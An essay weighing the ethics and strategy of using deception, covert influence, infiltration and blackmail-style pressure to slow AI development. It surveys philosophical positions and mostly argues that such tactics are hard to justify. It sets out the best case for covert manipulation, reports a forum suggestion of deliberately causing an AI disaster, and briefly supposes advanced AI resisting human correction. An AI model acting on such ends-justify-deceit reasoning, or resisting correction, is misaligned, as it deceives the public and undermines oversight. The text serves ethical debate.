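# Deception and covert political pressure as ways to slow AI development: the ethics and the strategy

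## The proposal and the tactics it covers

Slowing AI means delaying or stopping the development of more capable artificial intelligence, whether by law, agreement, persuasion or obstruction. Most people who want this pursue it through open advocacy, making sincere claims under their own names to try to change policy or minds. Some have asked whether the danger is great enough to justify lying, hidden influence campaigns, infiltration of companies or threats. The question is partly ethical, and moral philosophers have long argued about deceit and coercion for good ends. It is also strategic, because a tactic can backfire, leaving its cause worse off than if nobody had used it.

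The people who raise the question mostly belong to the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, advocates, funders and forum writers who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Their worst fear is human extinction. Developers train modern AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet verify what goals a trained system will pursue. If a system far more capable than any person had goals that conflicted with human survival, it might resist correction and eventually kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The community also worries more broadly about losing control of AI, since people could survive but no longer decide what happens to them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI,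 the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledged in an essay quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* that even with well-behaved AI "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

People disagree about whether AI development should be slowed. Opponents argue that delay would postpone AI's benefits and could let less careful countries develop it first. But the moral problem about tactics arises for someone who sincerely believes that slowing AI would help, so an argument with that person has to start from that belief.

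Events in 2026 have made the belief more urgent and less eccentric. On 5 November the nonprofit evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR estimated that benchmark scores there had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own help with the research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that the estimate covers only tasks that are easy to measure. Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to its conclusions.

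Calls to slow AI development now also come from inside AI companies. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI firms, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development. The newsletter writer thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. On 30 November Amodei went further and delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, though he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

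Open advocacy has had some effect, which weakens the claim that honest means are hopeless. But so far it has won only a request for tools and a six-week delay, which someone who expects extinction could see as too little.

The temptation to go further rests on a simple calculation. About eight billion people are alive, so someone who thinks a tactic would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of one percentage point can conclude that it would save eight million lives in expectation. Compared with that, distributing a false leaflet or frightening an executive seems a minor harm. Shortage of time adds to the temptation, because honest persuasion is slow and the usual penalties for dishonesty (lost allies, a ruined reputation, a public that stops listening) tend to come late. Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, and anyone who takes that literally may give little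 weight to a scandal in three years' time.

If the tactic backfires and raises the chance of extinction by the same tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss is eight million lives. The calculation doesn't help determine whether the tactic is more likely to reduce the risk or increase it.

### Where the question arose

Two essays published in 2022 brought the idea of slowing AI into open discussion within the AI safety community. *Slowing Down AI*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, where much of that community debates, dates them to 5 April and 22 December.

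The April post "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", by the pseudonymous writer lc, opens with an analogy to Israel's efforts to delay an Iranian nuclear weapon. Israel does not trust missile defence alone to protect it, so it also gets allies to impose sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to persuade nuclear scientists to defect. Delay is worth having even if Iran eventually gets the weapon. Many of the forum's readers, lc observed, thought advanced AI a worse prospect than an Iranian bomb and had little hope of making it safe in time. Yet they hardly ever tried to get the leading researchers to stop, and lc had the impression that the idea was almost taboo.

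lc's actual proposal was much milder than the analogy. The post recommends outreach and nonviolent resistance aimed at researchers at companies such as DeepMind, in addition to technical safety work. To keep critics from imagining something worse, lc described a real attempt, which involved joining the public chat server of EleutherAI, a nonprofit collective that released large language models, and arguing politely with its members for about an hour. Some of them conceded that publishing a particular piece of research had been a mistake. lc admitted to having no idea whether the talk did any lasting good, but had a sense that it did. The evidence is thin in any case, because those members were already worried about AI. The post ends with a plea for someone to found an institution that would do such outreach properly, by talking to the same people more than once and helping them find other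 careers.

The post neither calls for deception, threats or infiltration nor rules them out. The closest it comes to a limit is the word "nonviolent", and its analogy includes sabotage, which lc says generally works. Some comments went further than the post. One reader wondered whether it might take a limited disaster, deliberately caused with an AI system, to create the political will for a halt. Another admitted having had the same thought for about two years, but feared it could backfire. A third asked people not to physically harm researchers.

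In December, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts responded to lc's complaint about the taboo by trying to explain it. She suggested that people hear "slow down AI", picture industrial sabotage or terrorism, and so drop the thought as quickly as they can. Under the heading "Restraint is not terrorism, usually", Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, listed less dramatic options. People can decline to devote their careers or money to advancing AI, and can try to persuade researchers, funders and chip makers to do the same. They can go on television, write opinion pieces or science fiction, organise worried scientists, arrange precautions between laboratories, or use regulation to restrict the supply of computing power.

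A few items on the list come closer to covert pressure or secrecy. Grace includes getting people to stop even when they disagree, through "negotiation, payments, public reproof, or other activistic means". She also suggests publishing less, for instance through a journal that would verify a result and announce that it exists while holding back the details. But public reproof is open pressure, and the journal would deceive nobody because it would say what it was withholding. Grace does not propose lying, and she offers no theory of when lying would be wrong. She "could go either way" on whether any near-term effort to slow AI is a good idea, tentatively guesses yes, and mainly wants people to think about it.

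Two of Grace's supporting arguments nevertheless have conflicting implications for deception. The first is that if AI is as dangerous as she fears, spreading good information might achieve much of the coordination needed. The whole world avoids eating sand without any treaty, because people understand that eating it is bad for them. A campaign of falsehoods would damage that mechanism. The second is that obstruction needs little understanding. Ignorant regulators routinely slow things down, and public dislike has held back genetic engineering without most people knowing how it works. Grace does not infer from this that false fears would serve as well as true ones, though a hasty reader could. She also advises that the less thought someone has given to a clever scheme, the more they should fall back on actions that are good on almost any view, which counts against that inference.

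### The range of tactics

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to build a large data centre outside a small town. A campaigner opposes it because she believes its chips will train a dangerous AI system, while the residents care about water, noise and electricity bills. An alliance between them is plausible, since local opponents of data centres were among the early leaders of the campaign to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But blocking the data centre might not achieve her aim. Holly Buck, quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, argues that a moratorium on data centres would not halt AI development and would only "change the geopolitics" of it.

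The campaigner can begin with open advocacy, giving her name and her real reason for opposing the site at the planning meeting. She can move to selective emphasis, talking only about the water the site will use and leaving out the company's promise to recycle most of it. She can also exaggerate, claiming that wells will run dry when the engineers reported only that they might in a severe drought. Each step makes her case more persuasive but a little less faithful to what she knows.

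Covert influence is political persuasion that hides who is behind it or why, even if every claim in it is true. The campaigner uses it if she secretly pays for the residents' advertisements. She is astroturfing if she invents the residents' group and passes it off as a spontaneous citizens' movement. Disinformation is spreading claims that one knows are false or misleading, such as a made-up story about cancer near similar sites.

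Infiltration and blackmail-style pressure target the company's own people. An infiltrator takes a job at the company and pretends to be loyal in order to hinder the project or steal its secrets. A campaigner using blackmail-style pressure threatens to expose or harm a manager or the firm unless the project stops.

### Content, source and purpose

A campaigner can hide or falsify the content of a claim, its source, or her purpose in making it. She can do any one of these without the others, so the tactics don't fall on a single scale from honesty to lying.

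The content of the invented cancer story is false, so it misleads the town no matter who tells it. This also means that anyone can in principle refute it by checking the health records, even without knowing where it came from.

The secretly funded advertisements deceive by hiding their source. Even if every figure in them is correct, they mislead the town council, because councillors treat the number and independence of objectors as evidence. Forty letters from forty households carry more weight than forty letters from one distant organisation, and checking the figures would not reveal which the council had received.

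Purpose is the hardest of the three to judge. Suppose the campaigner uses her own name, makes only true claims about water, and lets the residents assume that water is why she came. Political allies often have different reasons for wanting the same thing, and nobody owes every neighbour a full account of their motives. Her silence starts to matter when she and the residents want different outcomes. If the company offers a closed cooling system that uses almost no water, the residents may want to settle, while she needs them to keep fighting and can't honestly explain why without revealing her other motive. She would be lying if one of them asked whether she had another motive and she denied it.

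| Tactic | Content | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open advocacy | Sincere | Open | Open |
| Selective emphasis | True but partial | Usually open | Sometimes unspoken |
| Exaggeration | Overstated | Usually open | Sometimes unspoken |
| Covert influence | Often true | Hidden, or open with a hidden purpose | Hidden, or open with a hidden source |
| Disinformation | Knowingly false or misleading | Open or hidden | Usually hidden |
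| Infiltration | False assurances of loyalty | Usually a real person under a real name | Falsified |
| Blackmail-style pressure | Often true | Often known to the target, hidden from the public | Plain to the target |

Blackmail-style pressure fits the scheme badly because it need not involve deception. The threat may concern a real secret, and the manager understands what the campaigner wants. But she has taken away his free choice, so an objection to the threat has to rest on coercion.

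Many of these tactics are also crimes or breaches of contract. Depending on the country and the demand, prosecutors can treat a threat to expose a secret as blackmail, extortion or coercion, even if the secret is true. An employee who copies confidential files risks prosecution and a lawsuit, and one who leaks after signing a confidentiality agreement breaches a contract. Lying in a political campaign is often legal. Whether a tactic is legal is therefore a different question from whether it is moral, but any assessment of a tactic should include the risk of a trial. Violence against people goes further than these tactics and is a separate subject.

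### The ethical terms

Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its results are at least as good as those of any alternative. On this view a lie is wrong only when the speaker could have done something with better results, counting every effect on everyone, including the trust the lie destroys. Since nobody can foresee all the results, people who reason this way usually weigh each possible outcome by its probability. The campaigner would have to estimate the chances that the cancer story stops the data centre, that stopping it slows AI, that slowing AI prevents a catastrophe, and that someone finds her out.

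Deontology is a family of views on which some acts, such as lying to people, breaking promises to them or coercing them, are wrong because of the kind of act they are. Deontologists can care a great deal about results and still hold that there are things one may not do to people to get them. They disagree about whether such rules are absolute or give way when enough is at stake, which matters a good deal when the stake is human extinction.

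A deontological bar is a rule against a kind of act that applies even when breaking the rule seems likely to produce better results. The AI safety community uses this vocabulary in its own disputes, as in a February 2024 LessWrong post in which Mikhail Samin calls for "mechanisms to avoid deontologically dubious plans". How much a bar forbids depends on its wording. A bar against stating falsehoods would forbid the cancer story but allow the secretly funded advertisements, provided their figures were right. A bar against deceiving people would forbid both. Neither would forbid the campaigner's threat to the manager if the secret were true, so ruling that out requires a separate bar against coercion.

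## When deception or coercion for a good end could be justified

Someone can accept a bar against lying or coercion and still believe it has an exception for emergencies. Most people think a bystander may knock down a man who is about to stab a child, and few would blame her for lying to him about where the child had gone. The best case for using covert tactics against AI developers relies on this ordinary belief about defending others, and doesn't depend on act consequentialism. Its premises are:

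1. The companies that develop the most advanced AI impose a grave risk of death on people who have not consented to it.
2. Open advocacy will not reduce that risk in time.
3. A certain deceptive or coercive tactic would reduce it.
4. No less harmful tactic would do so.
5. A person may deceive or coerce others when nothing else will defend innocent people from a grave threat, as long as the harm she does is not out of proportion to the harm she prevents.

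Together these claims imply that the tactic is permissible as defence of others. Comparing deception with force makes the argument more persuasive. Breaking an attacker's arm seems worse than deceiving him, so it would be strange if a rescuer were allowed to injure him but not to lie to him.

Philosophers who write about self-defence and war usually place four conditions on harming someone to protect others. The target must be liable, meaning that by contributing to the threat they have lost their normal right not to suffer this harm. The harm must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would avert the threat. It must also be proportionate to the danger and have a reasonable prospect of averting it.

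### Testing the premises

The premise about risk is strongest on consent, since nobody asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept the dangers of advanced AI. But people live with many risks they never individually agreed to. Aircraft fly over houses under government safety rules, and householders may not threaten the pilots. The size of the danger would make AI development different. Hinton's estimate of the chance of human extinction is far above any risk a regulator would accept from an airline. If the true chance is one in a million, developers are much more like the airline. Informed people disagree widely about the figure, so a campaigner who treats developers as attackers is acting on one contested estimate.

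An AI developer also differs from a man with a knife in that he isn't trying to kill anyone. Some developers say they build advanced AI because less careful people would otherwise build it first. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is liable to defensive harm. Some think only a blameworthy person is liable, so a sincere and reasonable mistake protects him. Others think he is liable if he knowingly risked other people's lives. On that broader view, an executive who publicly acknowledges the danger and carries on is more likely to be liable than one who has never believed in it. This result is uncomfortable because it penalises candour. The theory of risk is unsettled more generally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, deontologists have only recently begun to ask what someone should do when they don't know whether an act will violate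 a constraint.

The claim that open advocacy is too slow depends on when dangerous AI will arrive, which nobody knows. A bystander at a stabbing can see that the police won't get there in time. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years can make a similar argument, though with less certainty, while someone who expects it in thirty years can hardly make it at all. Whether honest campaigning is failing depends on the political record of 2025 and 2026, and slow progress alone wouldn't show that it is.

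The effects of a political tactic are also harder to predict than those of a shove. A shove stops a stabbing directly, but a false story about AI has to pass through journalists, legislators, courts and rival companies, any of whom may react in a way the campaigner didn't expect. If she slows one company and a less careful one takes the lead, she may have increased the danger she meant to reduce. Some deontologists hold that in judging risky conduct we should discount its good consequences by the chance that they won't occur. On that view, she can count saving humanity in her favor only in proportion to the chance that her deception would save it.

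The premise that nothing less harmful would work is hard to establish. A campaigner who pays for secret advertisements could spend the same money on signed ones with the same figures in them. She therefore has to justify the extra effect of hiding her name, which exists only because her audience would consider her name relevant.

### What each tactic does to its target

The remaining premise, about what a person may do in defence of others, is most plausible when she deceives or coerces whoever poses the threat, but covert political tactics usually target other people.

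Disinformation deceives citizens, councillors and legislators, who aren't building anything dangerous. It is like lying to a passer-by to make him tackle the man with the knife, rather than lying to the man himself. The passer-by might have agreed to help if he had known the truth, but he might also have had a good reason to refuse. Because he isn't liable, the argument from defence of others doesn't justify deceiving him.

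One influential kind of deontology explains his complaint by a right not to be used without consent merely as a means to good results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this right with two cases. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto a track where it will kill one, but almost everyone condemns a surgeon who kills a healthy patient and gives his organs to five others. Diverting the trolley would save the five even if the one worker weren't there, whereas the surgeon needs the patient's body. Disinformation resembles the surgeon's act in this respect, although the injury is far smaller. The campaigner needs the citizens' votes and protests, and she gets them by giving the citizens a false belief.

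A defender of the tactic could answer that the citizens are among the people she is trying to save. But they also have something to lose if she is wrong, such as medical treatments that slower AI development would postpone, and the lie prevents them from weighing that loss for themselves. This was the philosopher Sissela Bok's central objection to lying. WWURA's *Lying*, a review of her 1978 book of that name, describes a lie as "a power play" that takes away the deceived person's ability to make an informed choice. Lee's *Perspective of the Deceived* quotes Bok as writing, "Deception, then, can be coercive".

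Covert influence is a milder form of the same thing. A hidden sponsor who gives a council accurate figures misleads it only about who objects, so proportionality is easier to satisfy. But the council still isn't liable, and the sponsor could run signed advertisements instead, which counts against necessity.

Liability is a much stronger justification for blackmail-style pressure than for deceiving voters. An executive who orders the training of a system he believes could kill millions bears some responsibility for the danger, so he has less ground for complaint than they do. But that doesn't make him liable to every kind of pressure. A threat to reveal his affair would also hurt his family, who have done nothing wrong. It would also be unlikely to succeed, because his firm could replace him the following week.

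A threat to reveal something about the company's conduct has a different problem, which is that the bargain would keep that information from the public. Suppose a campaigner discovers that the firm concealed a dangerous test result, and she offers to keep quiet if it cancels a project. The public has a strong claim to know about the result. Publishing it would coerce nobody and might lead a regulator to act against the whole industry. Disclosure is therefore usually available, and better, in the cases where blackmail looks most justified.

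Infiltration breaks a promise to an employer and to the colleagues who rely on it. A promise to help with serious wrongdoing may not be binding, and few people would criticise a getaway driver who breaks his word to the robbers and goes to the police. But the driver may have changed his mind, whereas an infiltrator gives her word intending to break it. She also deceives people with very different degrees of responsibility, from the executives who decide what to build to safety researchers and cleaners. An employee who joined sincerely and later reports a danger has a better defence, since she didn't obtain her colleagues' trust by fraud. Outsiders can also see inside a company without infiltrating it, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed, although an invited visitor may be unable to publish much of what it finds.

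### Whether legislators have a right to the truth

Lying to people who threaten no one could also be justified on grounds other than the defence of others. Suppose an advocate privately believes that human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, is decades away but could kill everyone when it arrives. She expects a committee of legislators to shelve a bill to slow AI development if they hear her real forecast, so she testifies that human-level AI is five years away.

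She can't easily call this an emergency. If she is right about the date, she has decades to persuade people honestly, so her own belief weakens the case for lying. She might reply that laws take a long time to work and that starting early is safer. That is a respectable argument, but she could make it to the committee openly instead of lying.

An act consequentialist would weigh the results. The bill might pass because of her testimony and eventually help prevent a catastrophe. But if the five years in her forecast pass without human-level AI, legislators may discount later warnings, including true ones. Many consequentialists favour a firm rule against lying because they expect it to produce better results than case-by-case calculation. But if lying really would produce the best results overall in this case, an act consequentialist would have no further objection to it.

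Immanuel Kant held that lying is always wrong. His essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797) answers the French writer Benjamin Constant, who had criticised "a German philosopher" for holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is hiding in our house. Constant argued that duties correspond to rights, so we owe the truth only to someone who has a right to it, and "no man has a right to a truth that injures others".

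Kant replied that truth isn't a possession that some people have a right to and others don't. He conceded that a householder who lies does no wrong to a murderer who unjustly forces him to answer. But he thought the lie wrongs humanity in general, because it tends to make people stop believing declarations, and all contractual rights depend on that belief. He also considered how each answer might turn out. If the householder honestly says his friend is at home, the friend may already have slipped out and escape. If the householder lies and says the friend has left, and the friend really has left, the murderer may meet the friend in the street and kill him. Kant held that the liar would be answerable for that death, while a householder who told the truth would not be answerable for anything that followed.

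The argument about responsibility is weak. Telling the truth can have terrible results as easily as lying can, and Kant excuses the truth-teller by calling those results accidents, which assumes the strict duty he is trying to establish. The argument about contracts isn't much better in the murderer's case, since it is hard to see how one lie to a killer would endanger the practice of making agreements. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) calls this argument "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by Michaelis. It also classes Kant's essay as philosophy of law rather than ethics, which helps explain why Kant talks so much about contracts and courts.

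The false forecast supports Kant's argument better than his own example does. A committee can use expert testimony only if it can generally believe experts, and lying on the public record directly damages that trust. Kant was also discussing statements that a person can't avoid making, like the householder's, whereas the advocate volunteered a date and could have declined to give one. His essay applies less to covert influence, because it defines a lie as an intentionally false declaration and covert influence may not involve one.

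Constant's principle gives the advocate limited help, because the murderer would use the truth to kill someone, while the legislators would use it to decide how urgently to act. She could claim that an honest forecast "injures" future people because it makes the bill less likely to pass. But on that reading nobody has a right to any truth that might lead to a bad vote, so any faction in a legislature could justify deceiving opponents who it thinks vote badly.

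### Rules that give way when enough is at stake

Kant's strictness is harder to accept when the stakes are very high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects it with the saying "do justice though the world perish", which is usually figurative but applies almost literally to the dispute over AI development.

Threshold deontology is the main alternative. Its defenders hold that rules such as the one against torture apply even when breaking them would do some good, but stop applying once the consequences of obeying them become bad enough. If the threshold is between two lives and a thousand, it would be wrong to torture an innocent person to save two others but permissible to save a thousand. Alexander explains in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that the forbidden act may even become mandatory beyond the threshold. Some versions use a single fixed threshold. Others use a sliding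 scale, on which a minor wrong such as a false forecast would take less to justify than a serious one such as cruel blackmail.

Eight billion lives would exceed any threshold that philosophers discuss. However, the advocate's lie would only slightly reduce the probability of those deaths, and it is unclear how the theory should count that. If she may multiply the number of lives by the reduction in probability, then a reduction of one in a million in the chance of extinction is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, well over a threshold of a thousand. The rule against lying would then stop applying to almost anyone who works on nuclear war, pandemics or AI, including people on opposite sides of the same bill.

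A stricter version avoids this. Cook, in a thesis defending moderate deontology (another name for the threshold view), describes the troubling cases as catastrophes that "could only and certainly be prevented" by violating a constraint. The false forecast meets neither condition, because other people may get the bill passed honestly, and the bill may fail or do no good even if the committee believes her. Requiring certainty is probably too strict, since almost nothing in politics is certain, but without some requirement of high probability the threshold rules out little.

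Philosophers also dispute where the threshold should lie, and nobody has a good explanation of why it should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. Alexander noticed that having any threshold leads to a strange result. Suppose that if one more person were in danger, it would become permissible to kill an innocent man to save everyone else. It might then be permissible to pull another person into danger, because the killing would rescue her too. In the political case, the advocate can cross the threshold without pulling anyone into danger, by raising her private estimate of the risk, and she has a motive to do so.

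Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, summarises Alexander's worry that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", while Cook defends moderate deontology against that charge. A threshold may be defensible even if its exact placement is arbitrary, since speed limits are arbitrary in the same way and still useful. But an advocate of deception or coercion is roughly in the position of a driver who chooses her own speed limit and reads her own speed with nobody checking.

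Even if she were clearly past the threshold, that would show only that the rule no longer forbids the lie. The lie would still have to be justified on consequentialist grounds, so its expected results would have to be better than those of honest testimony.

### Guilt, punishment and public scrutiny

Walzer (1973) argued in *Political Action* that a political act can be the right thing to do and still leave the person who does it guilty of doing wrong. He called this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. On this view, an advocate could be right to lie when the lie promises better results and the stakes are high enough, and still have done wrong.

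In one of Walzer's examples, a decent candidate can win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest local party boss. Walzer hopes the candidate will make the deal, but wants him to know it is wrong. In the other, a new leader has always condemned torture, but he orders that a captured rebel be tortured because the man probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Utilitarians might say the leader has simply made a hard decision correctly. Walzer thought this misdescribes how people behave when they break moral rules, because they offer excuses as well as justifications, and offering an excuse means admitting a fault.

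The candidate's reasons for hesitating should also worry an advocate whose influence depends on her reputation for honesty. Some of his supporters back him because they believe he doesn't make such deals. He may also wonder whether he wants the deal for the cause or for his own career, and fear that it will keep him from achieving the things that made the election worth winning.

Walzer gives her only limited encouragement. He writes about politicians, who claim to act on the public's behalf and whose office makes them responsible for outcomes. They may have no right to keep their hands clean, he wrote, but this "is not so clearly true of the rest of us". He also wanted wrongdoers to be punished. People who practise civil disobedience break the law for moral reasons and accept the punishment, whereas politicians who break moral rules for reasons of state seldom face any. If it were possible,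 Walzer would have us honour them for the good they did and punish them for the bad. Without punishment, they might break the rules too readily, since they can never be sure they have found the best way to get the results they want.

The advocate's lie works only while it stays secret, so she has to avoid punishment at least until the bill passes. She might plan to confess afterwards, which would partly meet Walzer's demand, but the legislators might then repeal the bill. A good outcome would not clear her either, because, as Walzer pointed out, political outcomes almost always have many causes, and her lie might have contributed very little to it.

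Bok, as Fullinwider paraphrases her in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, starts from a strong presumption against lying. Everyone benefits when most people tell the truth, and a liar takes that benefit while leaving others to keep up the practice. The presumption can be overcome, but before lying, a person should look for truthful alternatives and weigh the benefits and harms, including the effect on the general practice of truthfulness. They should then ask how other reasonable people would judge their reasons. Because liars easily convince themselves, they should also consult actual people where they can, including some with different allegiances. Bok considers a lie justified only if a reasonable public would accept it on learning of it.

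Bok's test allows the lie to the murderer, because almost anyone would want a friend to protect them that way. The false forecast is much harder to justify under the test, because the advocate would have to defend a policy of letting experts falsify their predictions whenever they think the danger is great enough. Her audience would include people who consider AI risk exaggerated, and others who fear a different catastrophe and could use the same policy to deceive her. The advocate also relies on utilitarian reasoning, which Bok found unsatisfactory, according to EBSCO's summary of *Lying*, because consequences become harder to compare as acts become more complex. Few acts have more complex consequences than an attempt to change the course of a technology.

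The advocate could object that most people don't understand AI well enough for their approval to matter, but Bok's test concerns a public that has heard the reasons. Reasons that would persuade people the lie was necessary would probably also persuade them the bill was necessary, so she could give those reasons instead of lying. This answer is incomplete, because there might be no time to explain. People also accept some deception, such as undercover policing, under rules they approved in advance. However, that exception applies more to supervised officials and does little to justify deception by an advocate who answers to nobody.

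### Covert resistance by citizens

Candice Delmas gives private citizens more freedom in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). On the standard account, civil disobedience is public and nonviolent, and those who practise it accept the legal penalty. Delmas argues that people may also resist serious injustice in ways that are covert, evasive, violent or offensive, and that resistance is sometimes a duty. Resistance to an unjust society often has to be covert to work, as Crooked Timber's *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018) explains when discussing her argument. For example, Americans who helped runaway slaves escape to Canada had to keep their plans secret.

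Delmas derives the duty to resist from the same principles that other philosophers use to defend a duty to obey the law. Two of these principles bear most directly on AI. A duty to support just institutions can require people to challenge officials who keep the public ignorant of important matters, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Duty to Resist* gives Edward Snowden's disclosures as an example. A Samaritan duty requires people to help others in evident danger of severe harm, unless helping is needlessly or excessively risky for the helper.

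These principles could justify an AI company employee secretly giving a journalist proof that her employer hid a dangerous test result. She conceals something from the company, but the public ends up better informed, whereas the advocate who lies about her forecast misleads the public's representatives. In Delmas's examples, people deceived slave-catchers or revealed government secrets to citizens, but they didn't deceive the citizens whose judgement they hoped to change. The Samaritan duty also doesn't fit the advocate's case well, because the danger from a technology she expects in several decades isn't evident to the people she is addressing.

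Another difficulty is who may start a struggle on other people's behalf. Much of the burden of resistance can fall on the people it is supposed to help, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the question of how far they are entitled to refuse to be represented. The advocate claims to act for everyone alive, but some of those people would oppose slowing AI if she asked them, perhaps because they hope it will cure a disease they have. She can't consult eight billion people, but she has given false information to a committee of elected legislators, one of the few bodies that can make such a decision for even some of them.

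### What a state may do

Governments routinely deceive and coerce through their intelligence services, and many people who would condemn a private blackmailer accept at least some of this. In *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022), the philosopher Cécile Fabre defends espionage, including deception and in some circumstances blackmail, but only as a necessary and proportionate means of protecting people from violations of their fundamental rights. An official who helps to run a murderous programme therefore has a weaker complaint against pressure than a clerk who happens to know a password.

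Fabre's argument depends on the rights at stake, so a private person could try to use it. But a well-run intelligence service compares several sources before it acts and answers to ministers and courts, who can stop it. A lone activist has none of these safeguards, so her mistakes are more likely to go uncorrected. Fabre's reasoning wouldn't excuse the false forecast either, since legislators considering a bill aren't violating anyone's fundamental rights. A government that lied to its own legislature about AI would have even less excuse than the advocate, because it has more lawful ways to act.

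Some threats might justify a state in going further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* recounts that Walzer returned to the idea of dirty hands in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), where he appealed to "supreme emergency". He meant a danger both terrible and close, like the one Britain faced early in the Second World War. Human extinction would be terrible enough to qualify, but people disagree about whether AI makes it close enough.

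One proposal would make coercion between states a standing part of AI policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that states can deter one another from racing for dominance in AI. A government would expect rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for dominance, and so might not make one. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

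Such a threat avoids some of the objections to private tactics. It deters only if the rival government knows about it, so the policy is public even if the means of sabotage are secret. The state making the threat also has some authority to protect its citizens, and it acts against the project it considers dangerous rather than deceiving the public. On the argument from defence of others, a government that knowingly endangers the whole world may well be liable to have its project disrupted.

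Necessity and proportionality are harder for states to satisfy. Unlike private campaigners, states can negotiate limits and ways to verify compliance, so they have more alternatives to exhaust before they turn to sabotage. Their mistakes could also do much more harm, because the other side might regard sabotage as an act of war. And a state may want to stop its rivals to win the race itself, in which case defence of others is only a pretext.

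In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned whether the arrangement would be stable and disputed the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas sabotage would have to come before a rival succeeded, relying on intelligence about how far its research had advanced. A government that overestimated its rival's progress might strike a project that posed no immediate danger, while one that underestimated it might act too late. This objection is more about whether sabotage would work than whether a state has the authority to use it, so a state's right to defend its citizens doesn't answer it.

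## Why many consequentialists still keep firm rules against lying

Someone who judges acts only by their results can still object to the advocate's false forecast, because it may damage the legislators' trust. *Naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* explains that ignoring indirect harms like this one is commonly called "naive consequentialism." The surgeon who kills a patient for his organs makes the same mistake if he counts the lives he saves but forgets that people would stop trusting doctors.

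Many consequentialists think the advocate shouldn't estimate the results of a lie at all. Even if she included the lost trust in her estimate, she could judge it small compared with human extinction, and lie. Their position is consistent, because the standard for judging acts needn't be the method for choosing them. An investor who cares only about returns may earn more by forbidding herself to trade on hunches, even though a few of them would have paid. The philosopher Chappell makes a related point about attitudes, that consequentialists may have reason to cultivate a mistaken one if having it would lead to better results.

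Whether the advocate should adopt a firm rule against lying depends on how often she would misjudge the consequences of a lie, and on how other people would respond to someone who decides case by case whether to lie.

### Why people misjudge their own good causes

In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and was one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued that people can't trust their own feeling that a harmful act is justified. His example is the revolutionary who sincerely believes he is morally better than the corrupt rulers he wants to replace, then becomes corrupt once he has replaced them. His explanation is that ancestors who seized power for what they took to be the good of the tribe, and then used it for themselves, left more descendants, so people inherited both the sincere belief and the later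 selfishness. He compares the brain to a computer running on "corrupted hardware", whose faulty conclusions look to their owner like plain facts.

From this he derives the absurd-sounding rule that, for the good of the tribe, nobody should cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He prefers this to a milder wording about acts that only "seem" beneficial, because people would reply that in their case the benefit was real.

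A hypothetical example shows how much damage such a bias can do. Suppose political advocates are tempted to tell 1,000 lies, of which 50 would do good overall and 950 would do harm. If 45 of the good lies and 45 of the harmful ones seem justified to them, they are right half the time when they feel sure. Now suppose bias makes 285 of the harmful lies seem justified. The advocates feel just as sure, but they are right in only 45 of 330 cases, or about one in seven. Lying whenever it seemed justified would then do more good than harm only if the average good lie did more than six times as much good as the average bad one did harm.

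Yudkowsky still judges the rule by its results, and calls his view "reflective consequentialism". He wouldn't apply the rule to a society of AI systems that had accurate judgement and no tendency to become corrupt. He also imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm they do to others when they benefit themselves. They would need a rule against being too scrupulous, because otherwise they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up somebody's oxygen.

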